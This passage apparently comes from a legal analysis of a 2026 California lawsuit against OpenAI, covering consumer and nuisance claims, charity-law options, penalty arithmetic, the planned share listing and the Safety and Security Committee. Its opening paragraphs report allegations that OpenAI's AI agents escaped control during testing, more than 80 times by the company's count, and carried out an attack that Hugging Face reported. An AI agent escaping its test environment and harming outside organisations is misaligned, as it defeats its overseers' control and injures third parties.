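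Bonta's investigation began in September, and he served a subpoena on the 30th. Less than seven weeks later, he filed the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* in San Francisco Superior Court. He alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by using a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, without the safeguards it builds into released products. He also alleges that OpenAI misled people by promising strict controls and constant oversight. He says OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its AI agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack, and that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it.

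Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the danger to the public. According to Xinhua, he is also asking for penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, the return of money that OpenAI obtained improperly, and the surrender of any profits from the violations.

One of the more damaging allegations is that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had disclosed only 27 publicly. The gap alone does not prove concealment, because some of the incidents may have affected only OpenAI's own systems. But Duball reports that OpenAI had sent incident notices to 100 outside organisations by 30 September, so the problem extended well beyond Hugging Face.

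Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. His office wrote that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about, and answered the subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) that the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office, published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. He also complained that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified.

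Seven weeks is a short time to produce records on this scale, so some of the alleged obstruction may be ordinary delay. Refusing to describe all the known incidents would be harder to excuse, and might also break the California agreement, which requires OpenAI to give the office "timely information about its operations" for their regular meetings. OpenAI could answer that this promise applies to the meetings and not to a hostile investigation.

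### Why California used consumer and nuisance law

The cover of Bonta's complaint cites the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the Civil Code's provisions on public nuisance, which cover interference with rights that a community shares. The introduction does not mention charity law or the California agreement. Elizabeth Kim, who signed the agreement for the attorney general in 2025, is not among the eight lawyers listed on the cover, so a different team may be running the case.

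| | Unfair competition and public nuisance | Charity law and the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Main defendants | Any business or charity responsible for the practices | The foundation and its directors |
| What Bonta must prove | Illegal or misleading practices, or a danger to the public | A breach of duty or a broken commitment |
| Money | Penalties, restitution and surrendered profits | Repayment to the charity |
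| Likely orders | Safer testing and accurate public statements | Compliance with the agreement, or new directors |
| Main difficulty | Showing what OpenAI told the public and how it put people at risk | Delaware's deference to directors' judgment |

Consumer protection claims have several advantages for Bonta. He does not have to prove that any director was disloyal or grossly negligent. He can sue OpenAI Group directly, although only the foundation is a party to the agreement. California law governs the claims, whereas Delaware law defines the directors' duties, as the agreement states. OpenAI also cannot use his decision not to object to the recapitalization as a defense, because that decision did not concern how OpenAI tests its models.

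The Unfair Competition Law also applies to OpenAI's competitors, which no charity controls. Four nonprofits relied on it on 12 November, four days before Bonta did, in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). They sued Anthropic, Google, Meta and two SpaceX companies as well as OpenAI Group and the foundation. One of their lawyers is Tyler Whitmer, who co-wrote Not For Private Gain's statement on the restructuring. The nonprofits would probably lack standing to enforce the foundation's purpose, but they can sue the foundation under this law if they can show that the practices they challenge cost them money or property. Private plaintiffs cannot collect penalties under it.

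A consumer case, however, leaves the foundation's governance largely alone. A judge could order OpenAI to isolate its test systems, but would be unlikely to replace foundation directors who had failed to supervise the testing or to give the Safety and Security Committee its own engineers, because those are remedies for a breach of charitable duty. Boone notes that at least eight other states had already brought consumer claims against OpenAI over ChatGPT's effects on users, but only California and Delaware have the agreements and the authority over the foundation that a strong charity case would need.

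Bonta could still bring such a case, since the agreement reserves all his rights. The Unfair Competition Law also covers practices that are "unlawful" under other statutes, which might let him add a violation of charity law to the present suit. He alleges that OpenAI's culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. Proving that would also give him much of what he needs to argue that the company's directors broke the mission-only rule in its charter and that the foundation let them. If OpenAI also gave his office false assurances about its testing during the 2025 review, he could argue that his promise not to object no longer binds him.

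### Could the charity pay the penalties?

A penalty on the foundation would come out of charitable assets and go to state and local government. An attorney general who is supposed to protect the charity's property would therefore be taking some of it. The foundation's charitable status is unlikely to shield it from a penalty, since California's Supreme Court abolished charities' general immunity from injury claims in 1951.

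The penalty depends on how a judge counts violations. If each of 80 losses of control were one violation by each defendant, the total would be $400,000. If the judge instead counted one violation for each of a million Californian users whom OpenAI had misled, each defendant would owe $2.5 billion. Judges can set a lower figure, but they may consider a defendant's wealth, and the foundation had assets of about $167 billion at the end of 2025. Because nearly all of that was OpenAI stock and rights to more of it, the foundation would probably have to sell shares or borrow to pay a large penalty.

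A penalty on OpenAI Group would hurt the charity less than a penalty on the foundation. With a 26% stake, the foundation would bear about $650 million of a $2.5 billion penalty, and the other shareholders would bear the rest. Bonta could therefore seek penalties from the company alone and only court orders against the foundation. If he thought specific foundation directors were to blame, he could use charity law to make them repay the foundation, as Hawaii tried to do with the Bishop Estate's trustees.

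The foundation's most obvious defence is that the company ran the tests and made the public statements, and that a shareholder is not normally liable for what a company does. But this defence is awkward for a charity that promised to oversee safety, because the more convincingly its lawyers show that it had no part in the testing, the more easily Bonta or Jennings can argue that its directors neglected their duty.

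### The planned share listing

OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing on 8 June 2026. Sacra, which researches private companies, puts the target valuation at more than $1 trillion. It also reports that Sarah Friar, the finance chief, told employees in August that OpenAI aimed to list by 2027.

A listing would not by itself require 21 days' notice to California. But if bankers or investors first asked the foundation to weaken its Class N rights, the foundation would have to notify the attorney general before agreeing.

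A coalition of critics has asked Bonta to act before the listing, according to an announcement by Economic Security Project. The coalition wants him to commission an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets, make sure the nonprofit receives what it is owed, and review whether the foundation's governance protects it from conflicts of interest. A high share price at the listing would not show that the 2025 exchange was unfair, because the foundation's 26% would rise in value along with everyone else's shares.

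A listing would make some of the directors' outside interests easier to judge. Federal rules require a listed company to disclose transactions above $120,000 in which a director or senior executive has a material interest, so a prospectus should describe any such interest in the Cerebras contract. The condition on independent directors would also matter more. Stock exchanges normally require a majority of independent directors but exempt companies in which one holder has more than half the votes in board elections. OpenAI Group would probably qualify for this exemption because the foundation appoints the whole board, so the agreements with the two states would be the main rules requiring an independent majority.

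The Safety and Security Committee would face the hardest test, because stock market investors would reprice the company daily in light of its decisions. If the committee halted the release of a new model and a company worth $1 trillion lost 5% of its value, a 26% stake would fall by $13 billion, more than half of the $25 billion that the foundation has committed to health and AI safety. The mission-only rule forbids the committee's members to consider stockholders' financial interests in such a decision, even though the foundation is one of the largest stockholders.
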